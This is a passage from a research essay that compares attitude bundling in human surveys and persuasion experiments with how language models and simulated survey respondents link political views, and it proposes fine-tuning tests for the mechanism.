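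If a model is fine-tuned on 200 answers from one domain, these survey figures predict that its answers in other domains will shift by 0.51 for each unit of shift in the training answers. Uniform random error would hardly change that prediction, because it lowers c and r by the same proportion and leaves the ceiling, c/r, unchanged. So the argument about measurement error matters a lot for predicting one answer from another, but much less for predicting the effect of a large training set.

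Averaging removes noise, but it also removes real opinions that are specific to one issue, so the averaged figure should not be treated as the true correlation and the other as an error. Someone may want lower government spending in general but support food stamps because they once needed them. An average over twenty economic questions almost erases that view.

Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) also question how much of the instability in people's answers is measurement error. They used surveys from the United States and Britain to identify people who knew "what goes with what", meaning which side of each issue belongs with which party. People mostly held stable views when they had this knowledge and also agreed with their party. This knowledge would probably matter less if bad questions were the main cause of the instability. Freeder, Lenz and Turney concluded that only about 20% to 40% of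 Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

An average correlation may therefore describe very few people. If attitudes on different issues correlated at 0.5 among 30% of the public and not at all among everyone else, the overall correlation would be 0.15, the same as in the election surveys. A model that learned mainly from the 30% would have attitudes bundled more than three times as tightly as the public's.

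### Party sorting and issue alignment

American politicians moved far apart after the early 1970s. Voters could have responded by bringing their views on different issues into line with each other, or by keeping their views and moving to the party that suited them better. The second process, called partisan sorting, does not require people's views on different issues to be closely linked.

Baldassarri and Gelman found mostly sorting. Between 1972 and 2004, the average correlation between an issue and party identification rose by 0.05 per decade, and the correlation with self-described ideology rose by 0.04. The correlation between pairs of issues rose by only 0.02 per decade. Moral issues such as abortion and gay rights changed most. They had almost no correlation with party in the early 1970s, but it then grew by 0.08 per decade.

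Even after three decades of sorting, few people held the complete bundle. In 2004, 40% of respondents called themselves Republicans or leaned that way. Only 6% of all respondents were Republicans who also called themselves conservative and took conservative positions on abortion, affirmative action and health insurance. The other 85% of Republicans differed from their party's bundle on at least one item, as did almost 90% of Democrats.

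Arithmetic explains some of the gap between the two trends. If party is all that links two issues, and each correlates with party at p, the issues correlate with each other at only p². Baldassarri and Gelman's trend implies that the average correlation with party rose by 0.16, from roughly 0.1 to between 0.25 and 0.3. Squaring those figures gives a rise of about 0.06 in the correlation between issues, close to the rise measured in the surveys. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that stronger correlations with party could account for most of the small increase in issue alignment.

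DellaPosta found something similar with a much broader set of questions. He used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about politics, morals, religion and daily life since 1972, and built a network of 219 attitudes for each survey up to 2016. The average correlation between attitudes rose modestly, but once he adjusted for party and ideology, it fell slightly.

The network's two largest clusters also grew, from 54% of the attitudes in 1972 to 69% in 2016. The attitudes that moved into them included views on whether most people can be trusted, whether astrology is scientific and whether older people should live with their children. DellaPosta compares this to an oil spill because the clusters spread to attitudes that used to be outside politics. The clusters became about 12% sharper, or about 10% after he adjusted for party and ideology, though the second result was only marginally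 significant.

His other results are less certain. When he repeated the analysis on resampled data, the growth of the two largest clusters varied so much that they may not have grown at all. Many pairs of questions appeared together in only some years, so he filled the gaps with estimates from a statistical trend. The network is some evidence that bundles have become broader, but weak evidence about any particular pair of attitudes.

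Studies that include later surveys tend to find more alignment. Kozlowski and Murphy (2021) revisited Baldassarri and Gelman's question with data from after 2004 and found that issue positions increasingly lined up with each other as well as with party. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, reports that ideology constrains the views of a dramatically larger share of the electorate than it did when Converse wrote.

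Hare (2021), in *Constrained Citizens?*, fitted a model with a single left-right dimension to the election surveys from 1980 to 2016. For each issue, the model estimates how sharply the chance of a conservative answer rises as a person's overall position moves right, and it lets that relationship change over time. Cultural issues and core values became more closely tied to the dimension, while economic issues remained tied to it. The answers of people who knew little about politics also came to follow the dimension more closely, narrowing the gap with people who knew a lot. Abramowitz, in *Peak Polarization?*, found that one liberal-conservative dimension largely explained ordinary Americans' policy preferences in the 2020 election survey, which asked about an unusually large number of issues.

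These findings conflict less than they seem to. Baldassarri and Gelman looked at one pair of questions at a time, in data that end in 2004. Hare's model pools many questions, which reduces noise, and covers another twelve years. The average correlation between two answers can stay low while a common dimension grows clearer. For testing a language model, the later surveys are the better guide to recent text, but pretraining data also contains older text from times when attitudes were less tightly bundled.

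Two more recent studies show that how tightly attitudes appear to be bundled depends heavily on the kind of question. *A political spectrograph* (2026) had people place themselves on an ideological scale, first in general and then issue by issue. The average of their issue placements largely matched their general placement, though it was slightly closer to the middle. But respondents interpreted the scale for themselves, so someone who identifies as conservative may well mark "conservative" on an issue without holding the usual conservative position.

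In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), Ma and Powell asked 376 American adults, recruited online, to rate their agreement with 64 statements of opinion on a five-point scale. Correlations between statements ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, and some were strong even across topics. For example, agreement that the government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one in the sample, so these figures may not hold for the whole country.

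Ma and Powell also trained statistical models on the survey itself to measure how well a person's answers predict their other answers. Given three answers to statements with similar wording, the models predicted the exact response to a new statement 47.7% of the time. Given three answers to dissimilar statements, chosen for their high correlation with the new one, they were right 44.4% of the time. Chance was 29.4%. Answers to dissimilar statements were therefore nearly as useful as answers to similar ones, but even models fitted to these respondents were wrong more than half the time. GPT-4o's own estimates of the correlations were much more extreme than the real ones.

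Sorting suggests a further test for language models. If a model represents party as the link between issues, training that reveals only a speaker's party should shift the model's view on each issue in proportion to that issue's correlation with party. Which issues shift most should also depend on when the model's training text was written. Party should have little connection with views on abortion in text from before the 1970s, so a model that learned only from such text should hardly change its view of abortion when further training makes it sound like a Republican.

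### Bundles that differ between countries

In much of the world, support for low taxes does not go together with traditional views on sex and the family, though Americans are used to seeing the two combined. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, examined surveys from 99 countries. A positive correlation between right-wing economic and right-wing cultural views was uncommon, and a negative correlation was more common.

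They describe the alternative as a contrast between protection and freedom. People at one end want the state to protect them economically and preserve the traditional way of life, while people at the other want fewer restrictions in both areas. This is as coherent as the American arrangement, because a person who values security has a reason to want both a generous pension and a stable moral order, and a libertarian has a reason to reject both. The American pattern is more typical of rich Western countries, especially among people interested in politics.

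The relation between economic and cultural views is therefore one of the best available tests of the bundle explanation. Suppose researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on arguments for redistribution, with details that place the speaker in a country where economic and cultural conservatism correlate negatively, and another copy on the same arguments from an American. If the model has learned each public's bundle, the first copy should become more traditional about the family and the second less traditional. Closeness in meaning between economic and family views cannot easily explain opposite results, because both copies are trained on the same economic arguments.

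Both copies might instead move in the American direction. Human text could still be the source, since American and other Western writing could dominate what the model learned. But the model would be applying one public's bundle to everyone, so it would fail a comparison with surveys from the speaker's own country. Researchers who compare a model only with American surveys could not detect this.

The training answers would have to indicate the speaker's country without giving other political signals. For instance, a speaker who mentions living under a communist government gives information about economics as well as location. One could check for this by putting the same background in a prompt without any economic answers, then subtracting any change it causes.

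### Tastes and lifestyles

Even political opinions and matters of taste, which are probably the attitudes with the least in common, are associated in surveys. In *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) calculated 22,572 correlations between pairs of items in the General Social Survey. In a later summary, DellaPosta wrote that a surprisingly large number of items seemingly unrelated to politics, from musical taste to belief in astrology, were associated with political ideology. Age, education and other demographic differences could not explain most of the ideological differences in lifestyle.

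DellaPosta, Shi and Macy explain these links through two social processes. People spend time with others who resemble them, and they pick up views and habits from each other. In computer simulations, the two processes together turned very small initial associations into large ones. If this is right, a drink or kind of music may be associated with the left for no deep reason. A model could predict such a link only by learning who likes what, which makes tastes useful for testing.

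Most of the correlations are small, which makes them a weak test. In a survey this large, an association can be statistically clear and still be little help in predicting a person's politics. If a preference divides the public in half and has a correlation of 0.1 with politics, using it to guess which political half a person belongs to would be right 55% of the time. By the earlier arithmetic, a training answer one standard deviation from the average should move the model's politics by only 0.1 standard deviations. Training on many tastes that all go with the same politics should move it further.

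Political views may also be linked to only certain kinds of taste. Praet and colleagues (2022), in *What's Not to Like?*, combined survey answers with the Facebook pages that more than 1,200 Americans had liked. Liberals and conservatives liked different news sources, commentators and pages about identity or religion, but there was little sign of such a divide in sports, food or music. However, Facebook likes are not a direct measure of taste, and musical taste did show political associations in the General Social Survey, so the two sources differ on music.

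If supporting a sports team is only weakly correlated with a person's politics, the bundle explanation predicts hardly any political lean in Terry's experiment with sports teams, so the absence of a clear lean is weak evidence against it. The large shift away from the original model's political answers still needs another explanation. A fairer test would first measure the correlation between supporting each team and political views, then include some preferences with much stronger political associations for comparison.

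If changing a model's taste in something strongly shifted its politics, even though the two are only weakly correlated in surveys, that would be a problem for the strict form of the explanation. The model could have learned the stereotype of the latte-drinking liberal from jokes and commentary, where the association is far stronger. The bundle would still come from text, but it would reflect a stereotype rather than people's actual attitudes.

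### Schwartz's circle of values

People's values are organised by more than party and ideology. In 1992 the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people everywhere recognise ten basic kinds of value that form a circle. Neighbouring values express similar motives and tend to go together. Values on opposite sides express conflicting motives, so a person who gives one high priority tends to give the other low priority.

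In order round the circle, the ten are self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation, which brings us back to self-direction. Universalism is concern for all people and for nature, while benevolence is concern for those close to us. Conformity and tradition share a segment in Schwartz's diagram. Two broad contrasts summarise the arrangement:

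- self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) against self-enhancement (power and achievement)
- openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition)

Schwartz tested the idea by asking people in 20 countries to rate 56 specific values, such as social justice or wealth, as guiding principles in their lives. He then placed the values on a flat map, with two values closer together the more strongly people's ratings of them correlated. The regions of the map came out in roughly the predicted order in most samples. Later work has extended this to many more countries and to a simpler questionnaire, in which respondents read a description of a person and rate how much that person is like them.

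In an ideal circle, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Values 36 degrees apart would correlate at 0.81, values at right angles at 0, and opposite values at −1. Correlations in real people's ratings are much weaker, because the questions are noisy and each value has features of its own. The order of the values around the circle is therefore better supported than the exact size of the correlations.

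Some of the opposition comes from how researchers process the data. Many people rate almost everything as important, which makes all the values correlate positively. To correct for this, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all of their scores. A person's ten scores then add up to zero, so a high score on one value forces lower scores on others. If the ten scores all vary by the same amount, their average correlation must be −1/9, or about −0.11, whatever people believe. Subtraction cannot by itself explain why power opposes universalism in particular, but it makes a few negative correlations poor evidence for the circle.

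The values are also less distinct than the list suggests. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) analysed answers from 20 countries to the short questionnaire in the European Social Survey. They found only seven distinct values instead of ten, because power merged with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. The values in each pair are neighbours, so the result fits a continuous circle better than ten separate values. Researchers should therefore not expect a model to separate values that a questionnaire cannot separate in people.

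The circle is useful for fine-tuning experiments because it makes predictions that party does not. It implies that training a model to put more weight on achievement should also raise power, lower benevolence and universalism, and have less effect on values at right angles to achievement. If the model's values instead lay on a single axis from good to bad, training that made it "better" in general should raise both achievement and benevolence, since most people regard both as good. As with people, the researcher would need to subtract the model's average score from its score on each value, both before and after training, because the model might have learned to endorse everything more strongly.

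The values in Schwartz's circle are related to people's politics, but the relationship varies by country. Piurko, Schwartz and Davidov (2011) compared people's values with where they placed themselves between left and right in 20 European countries. In the countries they classed as liberal or traditional, people who gave more importance to universalism and benevolence tended to place themselves further left, and people who gave more importance to conformity and tradition tended to place themselves further right. In post-communist countries, values explained little of where people placed themselves.

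The circle may also help explain why a person can be economically conservative without being culturally conservative, or the reverse. Support for redistribution seems to depend more on the contrast between universalism and power, while views on sex and the family seem to depend more on the contrast between openness and conservation. These contrasts are roughly at right angles, so a person's position on one is a poor predictor of their position on the other. Party politics can join economic and cultural conservatism, as it has in the United States, without changing the underlying values. If training on economics makes a model more traditional about the family but doesn't change its ratings of security and conformity, the model has probably learned the American party bundle rather than a general preference for order.

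## What happens in people when one attitude is changed

Surveys show which attitudes people tend to hold together, but not how changing one affects the others. The closest human counterpart to narrow fine-tuning is an experiment in which researchers change people's minds about one issue and then ask them about several others. In most such experiments, the other attitudes barely change, even in people whose opinions are fairly tightly bundled.

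### Why a correlation doesn't predict a change

Suppose again that yᵢ = λz + eᵢ, with λ at 0.5, so that any two attitudes correlate at 0.25. An experience that moves a person's shared leaning z by 1 moves every attitude by 0.5. An article about railway subsidies that changes only e for railways moves only that attitude. The survey correlation before the change is 0.25 in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether the other attitudes will move too.

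Attitude bundles do help us guess a stranger's other opinions from one. But we could infer much less from the stranger's support for a flat tax if we knew that they had opposed it until reading an article this morning.

A weak correlation between attitudes also does not rule out dynamic constraint. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, imagine a message that raises two uncorrelated attitudes by the same amount in everyone. The attitudes move together, but their correlation does not change.

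Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can separate differences between people from changes within them. Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, analysed Dutch and American data covering periods from six months to ten years. Correlations between people were larger than correlations between one person's changes over time, and some had the opposite sign. One-off surveys mostly measured differences between people. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *How we connect our political beliefs*, Brandt described a large survey correlation as a dividing line in society, not necessarily a link between attitudes in anyone's mind.

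Two attitudes that usually go together can move in opposite directions when one of them changes. Nepaul and Stern (2026), in *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, used repeated interviews with more than 86,000 people in Britain between 2014 and 2019. People who generally felt able to understand and influence politics also tended to believe that citizens have a duty to vote. But when someone's confidence in this ability rose unexpectedly, their sense of duty fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation a month later. This estimate comes from a statistical model, not an experiment, and the model assumes that a change in one attitude affects the others only after a delay.

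### Persuading people with newspaper articles

Coppock and Green's main experiment used real opinion pieces from national newspapers and magazines. They recruited 3,001 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and 2,524 through Lucid, a supplier of online survey respondents. Another 2,181 participants were "elites", meaning congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people who worked in finance.

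Each person read one of four libertarian articles or none. One article attacked subsidies for Amtrak, the American passenger railway; the others argued for a flat tax, criticised government health care for veterans, and defended Wall Street against regulation. Everyone then answered 16 questions, four on each topic. Since all the articles complained about government waste or interference, a reader who found one persuasive had an obvious reason to become more sceptical of government on the other three topics.

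The articles moved opinion on their own topics by an average of 0.42 standard deviations on Mechanical Turk, 0.22 among elites and 0.245 on Lucid, and the shifts were still detectable a month later. Opinion on other topics moved by an average of 0.004, 0.01 and −0.02 standard deviations, respectively. Of the 144 effects on other topics, nine were statistically significant, where about seven would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. No delayed movement appeared on these topics after ten days or a month.

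Across the three samples, the shift on other topics was −1.7% of the shift on the article's topic, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. (The paper originally printed 1.4%, which its *Errata* corrects.) Coppock and Green conclude that their respondents' attitudes were not dynamically constrained, meaning that changing one attitude did not change the others.

The pooled figure hides a difference between the samples, because their attitudes were not equally bundled to begin with. We can compare each result with the guess an observer should make about someone's answers on another topic after learning that their four answers on one topic were all one unit above average. The speaker inference formula gives a guess of 4c / (1 + 3r), where r is the average correlation within a topic and c is the average correlation between topics.

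| Sample | r | c | Shift elsewhere an observer should predict | Shift elsewhere after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elites | 0.39 | 0.22 | 41% | 6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 0.30 | 0.06 | 13% | 1% |
| Lucid | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0% | −9% |

(Both shifts are percentages of the shift on the original topic.)

The Lucid result is weak evidence against spillover because views on different topics were almost uncorrelated, so there was little reason to expect any. The elite result is much more informative because a journalist's views on tax predicted their views on Wall Street fairly well, yet changing their views on tax had little or no effect on their views on Wall Street. The confidence interval is wide, but even its upper end, 26%, is well below 41%.

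### Closer issues and explicit reminders

Railways and banking may be too far apart for most readers to connect, so Coppock and Green also tested more closely related issues. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". This raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 in a replication with 2,954 people. Answers to four later questions, about same-sex marriage and school prayer, hardly changed. Only one of the eight effects across the two samples was statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

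These attitudes correlated at between 0.26 and 0.65, high enough that a change in one could have spread to the others. But the two groups had answered different questions. People may think that a religious employer has a better case than other employers. If so, the added words did not change anyone's attitude, and there was no change to spread.

A third study avoids this problem. It repeated an experiment by Trump and White (2018) that showed people one of two versions of a graph of American income inequality. One version had a vertical axis from 0 to 100, which made the increase look small, and the other zoomed in, which made it look large. The share of people who believed that inequality had increased was 26 percentage points higher with the zoomed version in the original experiment and 23 points higher in the replication. Belief that the economic system is fair was 0.18 standard deviations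 lower in the original and 0.07 lower in the replication, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Both falls were in the expected direction, however. Their average, weighted toward the more precise estimate, is about −0.10 with a standard error of 0.06, which is compatible with either no spillover or a modest amount.

People can make their views more consistent when someone points out a contradiction. In the two samples from the hiring study, 30% and 24% of people gave inconsistent answers, such as preferring a smaller government but wanting more spent on education. Coppock and Green pointed this out to a random half of them, then asked about five other areas of spending. Among those who preferred a smaller government, pointing out the inconsistency lowered support for spending by 0.17 in one sample and 0.15 in the other, on a scale from −1 (cut all five) to +1 (increase all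 five). Too few people had the opposite inconsistency to tell whether it affected them too.

Politicians and activists hear such criticism all the time, which may be why their attitudes are so tightly bundled. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Groenendyk and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that fits this account. People gave more ideologically consistent answers about policy after questions reminded them of what liberals and conservatives are supposed to think. Some people with inconsistent views knew their views were inconsistent, so ignorance of the bundle cannot be the only reason people depart from it.

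A gentler hint that two issues are linked does not seem to be enough to make a change in one belief spread to the other. In *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, Keskintürk (2025) showed 2,414 people information about either inequality or social mobility. Some also read that experts think the two may be linked. The information changed beliefs about its own subject but did not clearly change beliefs about the other, with or without the hint. With the hint, the estimates were in the expected direction but very imprecise. Keskintürk posted the results online without trying to publish them in a journal, and writes that almost everyone who runs such experiments shelves them. If so, changes probably spread less often than the published studies suggest.

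### Where small spillovers appear

The best evidence for dynamic constraint comes from Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They ran two experiments, with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans. In the first of two stages, they measured everyone's attitudes and used the answers to build a network like DellaPosta's, in which strongly related attitudes are close together. They used the network to predict which other attitudes would change if a particular one did, and by how much, and registered these predictions in advance.

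They later randomly assigned the same people to a control group or to an attempt to change one attitude. The targets were attitudes toward terrorism and banking in the first experiment, and crime and banking in the second. The targeted attitudes changed, and so did some others. Attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more, and their changes were generally related to how much the targeted attitude had changed.

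Brandt told Grossmann that these further changes were "not big", since each is a secondary effect of persuasion that is itself modest. He also suggested that changes fade because each attitude is linked to many others in the network, and when one of those moves, the rest still hold the attitude in place.

Small effects on closely related attitudes need not conflict with Coppock and Green's results. If only one or two closely related attitudes changed, averaging across every other topic would make the effect look smaller. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt had also measured each person's attitudes beforehand, which makes small changes easier to detect. Coppock and Green themselves cite a case in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also affected opinions about gay rights.

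But a message about terrorism could directly give people a reason to change their minds about border control, even if their attitude to terrorism had no influence on their attitude to borders. The closer two issues are, the harder this is to rule out. So the network evidently predicted where attitudes would change, but we can be less sure that a change in one attitude caused the change in another.

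### Learning which side an issue belongs to

Opinion pieces give readers reasons for a position, while party cues, such as a statement that Democrats support a policy, show them who holds it. In another experiment Brandt described to Grossmann, people read about a farm subsidy policy they knew little about. Some learned that Democrats liked it, some that Republicans did, and the rest learned neither party's view. Partisans moved towards their own party's position, as in earlier research.

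The participants also rated how likely a person with one attitude was to hold another. After learning only which side liked the farm policy, they connected it with party and with almost every other attitude in the study.

This is a change in what people believe about the bundle, not in their other attitudes. People could conclude that supporters of the farm policy were probably pro-choice without changing their own minds about abortion. Speaker inference in a language model requires the same kind of knowledge.

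### Persuading a person and fine-tuning a model

Suppose fine-tuning a model on economics shifts its views on crime half as much as its views on economics. None of these experiments on people found that much spillover between separate topics, so the model would not be changing the way a persuaded person does. It could still be inferring what kind of person is speaking, as an observer would. That inference requires only static constraint, meaning that people who hold one view tend to hold the other. Among the elites in Coppock and Green's study, static constraint would justify a shift on the second topic about 40% as large as the shift on the first.

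Pretraining text is also better suited to learning the observer's skill. It contains the opinions of many authors, but it seldom records one author's views on many subjects before and after an article changed their mind about one of them. We should therefore expect a model to learn mostly how people differ from each other, and less about how one person's views change together.

The experiments on people count against one version of the bundle explanation, in which changing one of a person's attitudes changes others and a model copies this process from text. They don't count against speaker inference or shared geometry, but they don't support either one, since a large shift in a model could equally come from overlapping meaning or weakened safeguards.

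The two procedures also differ, so comparing them directly is risky. Someone who spends a few minutes reading an article about tax still has the same friends, party and memories afterwards, which help keep their other attitudes stable. Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts a model towards writing the answers about tax itself. A closer human comparison might be an experiment that shows people a stranger's answers about tax and asks them to predict the stranger's views on crime. If their predictions shifted about as much as the model's answers did, the size of the model's shift would no longer be surprising.

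Researchers could also test whether a model distinguishes a settled view from a new one. They would train one copy on right-leaning economics answers and another on the same answers plus a note that the writer had changed their mind about tax last week after reading a book. A new view on tax is a poorer guide to the rest of a person's politics than a long-held one. So if the model is inferring what kind of person wrote the answers, the second copy's answers about crime should shift less than the first's.

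The British data suggest another test. In those data, people who are more confident in their ability to understand and influence politics tend to endorse a duty to vote more strongly, but when a person's confidence rises, their endorsement tends to fall. Researchers could train a model to express more of this confidence, then ask it whether citizens have a duty to vote. The model should endorse the duty more strongly if it has learned how people differ, and less strongly if it has learned how individuals change.

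## Whether text and simulated respondents exaggerate the bundles

Politically engaged people have more tightly bundled attitudes than the wider public. If they also write most political text, a model could learn tighter bundles than the public actually has.

Researchers have studied who posts about politics and how much political text training data contain. They have also had models answer surveys as many different people to simulate a public. The simulated answers are usually more tightly bundled than real people's, often by a factor of two or more, but the training text is only one possible cause.

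### Who writes about politics

In *National Politics on Twitter* (2019), the Pew Research Center found that 10% of adult American users wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. A model learns from every piece of text, so people who write more influence it more. Suppose, as before, that two attitudes correlate at 0.5 among 30% of people and not at all among the rest. If that 30% writes 90% of the political text, the correlation is 0.15 when weighted by person and 0.45 when weighted by text, provided the two groups have the same average views and spread.

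Some of the most active users seem to have tightly bundled attitudes. *How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X* (2025) reports very high alignment across political topics and little for music and gaming. Multipliers, the accounts that mainly spread other people's posts, were more active than the influencers and more consistent across topics. *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (2024) found that social media discussions before Finnish elections had a pattern of alignment similar to that of legislatures, where people who agree on one issue tend to agree on the others.

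*Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025), by contrast, found little or no alignment between most pairs of topics when users' stances were inferred from the content of their posts. Grouping users by their connections gave slightly higher alignment. The Twitter study relied heavily on who retweeted whom, which may reveal a person's camp better than their words do. A language model is trained mostly on the words, so the Bluesky result is probably more relevant. However, Bluesky's users lean to the left, and correlations shrink when most people are on the same side.

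Wording can also connect issues that no single document discusses together. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, measured how easily one could tell the party of a speaker in the US Congress from their phrasing. The parties' phrasing differed little for more than a century, then diverged sharply from the early 1990s. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) scored American newspapers by how closely their language resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Using "death tax" instead of "estate tax" hints at a writer's party, and a model could use that clue to link views on tax with views on prisons.

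### What researchers know about training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They classified the documents with other language models, which labelled an average of 5.4% of pretraining documents as left-leaning or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in pretraining data, and 4.5 to 6.3 times as common in Olmo 3's post-training data.

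They also compared the documents' stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, with the models' stance. The two correlated at 0.88, and most base models already showed the relationship. This suggests that models pick up the balance of opinion on each issue from text, but it isn't evidence about bundles, because the study added up support and opposition separately for each issue.

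Suppose 60 of 100 authors favour more welfare spending and 60 favour more immigration. The same 60 people might hold both views, or only 20 might. The totals are the same either way, but the correlation between the two views is 1 in the first case and −0.67 in the second. The classifier also labelled any document without an evident lean as neutral, which could include writers who mix left-wing and right-wing positions.

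We know of no direct measurement of how strongly attitudes correlate within authors in pretraining text. Researchers would have to link documents by the same author, identify the author's stance on several issues, and weight each author by how much they wrote. They could then compare the result with a survey from the same country and period. This would be feasible for forum posts and newspaper columns, but many web pages don't identify their author. For now, the evidence for the second link of the chain, that text carries the correlations, is indirect.

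### A simulated public with too much constraint

The most detailed comparison between simulated and real bundles comes from Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They used three American surveys:

- 622 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who formed the control group of an experiment with newspaper opinion pieces and answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes
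- 856 people from the 2024 General Social Survey, who answered 12 questions on subjects including redistribution, guns, abortion and free speech
- 1,284 people who rated federal spending in five areas, including crime, terrorism and health care

Bang and colleagues gave a model each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and had it answer as that person. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-26B on all three surveys. In October 2026 they also ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, on the first survey only. In the table, 1 means the simulated public matches the real one.

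| Model and survey | Correlation between topics | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, opinion-piece survey | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, spending survey | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, opinion-piece survey | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
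| Gemma, spending survey | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, opinion-piece survey | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Correlations between topics were about 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong among simulated respondents as among real people, whereas two separate samples of real people differed by no more than 8% on this measure. Party explained about 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. Correlations within a topic were exaggerated less, at 1.2 to 2.4 times the human level on the two surveys that allowed the comparison. If a model's weights contain the same distortion, training it on one topic should shift its answers on other topics by more than correlations in human surveys predict.

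Qwen and Gemma's simulated answers were more strongly correlated than real people's, which is striking because the models answered each question separately, so two answers from the same simulated person could be related only through the profile. Real people's answers also share influences that no such profile records, such as a parent's job or a bad experience with a hospital.

GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme model on every measure. However, it gave all of a person's answers in one response, so its earlier answers could influence its later ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from the procedure and not the model.

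The models may be imitating politically engaged people. In Coppock and Green's experiment, which covered many of the same topics as the opinion-piece survey, views on different topics correlated at 0.22 among elites and 0.06 among Mechanical Turk respondents. The ratio, nearly four, is larger than Qwen's or Gemma's excess and somewhat smaller than GPT-6.1-Sol's. The comparison is rough because Bang and colleagues ignored the signs of the correlations, and doing the same with Coppock and Green's data would probably reduce the ratio. Still, much of the excess is about what one would expect from a model that had learned mostly from politically engaged writers.

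### Why adding noise seems to help

Researchers have tried to make simulated people less stereotyped by raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's choices more random), telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and adding a backstory. All three methods lowered the correlations for Qwen, but mainly by making each simulated person less consistent.

By the earlier formula for measurement error, halving the reliability of every answer halves the correlations between answers. These weaker correlations may look more human, but the underlying links haven't changed.

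Bang and colleagues tested this by having simulated people answer twice. They also sharpened the answers by shifting probability toward each simulated person's most likely responses until that person was about as consistent as a real one. The table shows results for Qwen relative to people on the opinion-piece survey, after adjusting each party's answers to match the human percentages.

| Information given to the model | Correlation between topics | Consistency | Correlation after sharpening | Consistency after sharpening |
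|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.66 | 0.94 |
| Profile and a reminder that people hold mixed views | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.59 | 0.93 |
| Profile and a life story | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.65 | 0.99 |

The life story made no difference once the simulated people answered consistently, though it had seemed to bring the correlation almost exactly to the human level. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases over ten days, while Qwen's simulated people did so in 15% to 18% of cases, depending on the method.

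This explanation fits Qwen better than the other models. Gemma's simulated people were already nearly as consistent as real ones, and raising the temperature barely changed their consistency or correlations. GPT-6.1-Sol's simulated people were at least as consistent as real ones. In both models, the excess correlation was clear without sharpening.

Real people differ from their party in lasting ways. In the earlier equation yᵢ = λz + eᵢ, the simulated people have too little stable e. Bang and colleagues added some by giving each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities and lasting departures from the party line on particular topics, with more departures for less engaged people. For Qwen, this lowered the correlation between topics to 1.10 times the human level, with consistency at 0.95.

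The prompt had to state the departures from the party line for each topic. When it gave them for only three of the five topics, correlations involving the other two stayed at 1.53 times the human level, almost the same as with no departures. The model seems to have followed the party line on topics where the prompt gave no departures. GPT-6.1-Sol had a different problem. It applied each departure to every question on a topic, which raised correlations within topics to about twice the human level.

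### Good at direction, poor at size

A model can predict which attitudes go together and still overstate how closely. Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o one answer from an imaginary person and asked it to predict another, for every pairing of their 64 statements. The resulting correlations matched the human ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two sets. The correlation was still 0.72 for pairs with little similarity in wording, so similar wording cannot explain most of GPT-4o's accuracy. But wording did bias the estimates, and GPT-4o usually overestimated the link between two statements when they were less closely related in people than their wording suggested.

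Most of GPT-4o's correlations were close to 1 or −1, but the method made them more extreme. For each pair of statements, Ma and Powell used five prompts, one for each level of agreement with the first statement, and set the temperature near zero. Suppose the predicted answers to the second statement were 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The prediction moves by only one point across the whole scale, but the correlation is still 0.87 because there is no variation between people to weaken it. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the direction of associations but poor evidence of their size.

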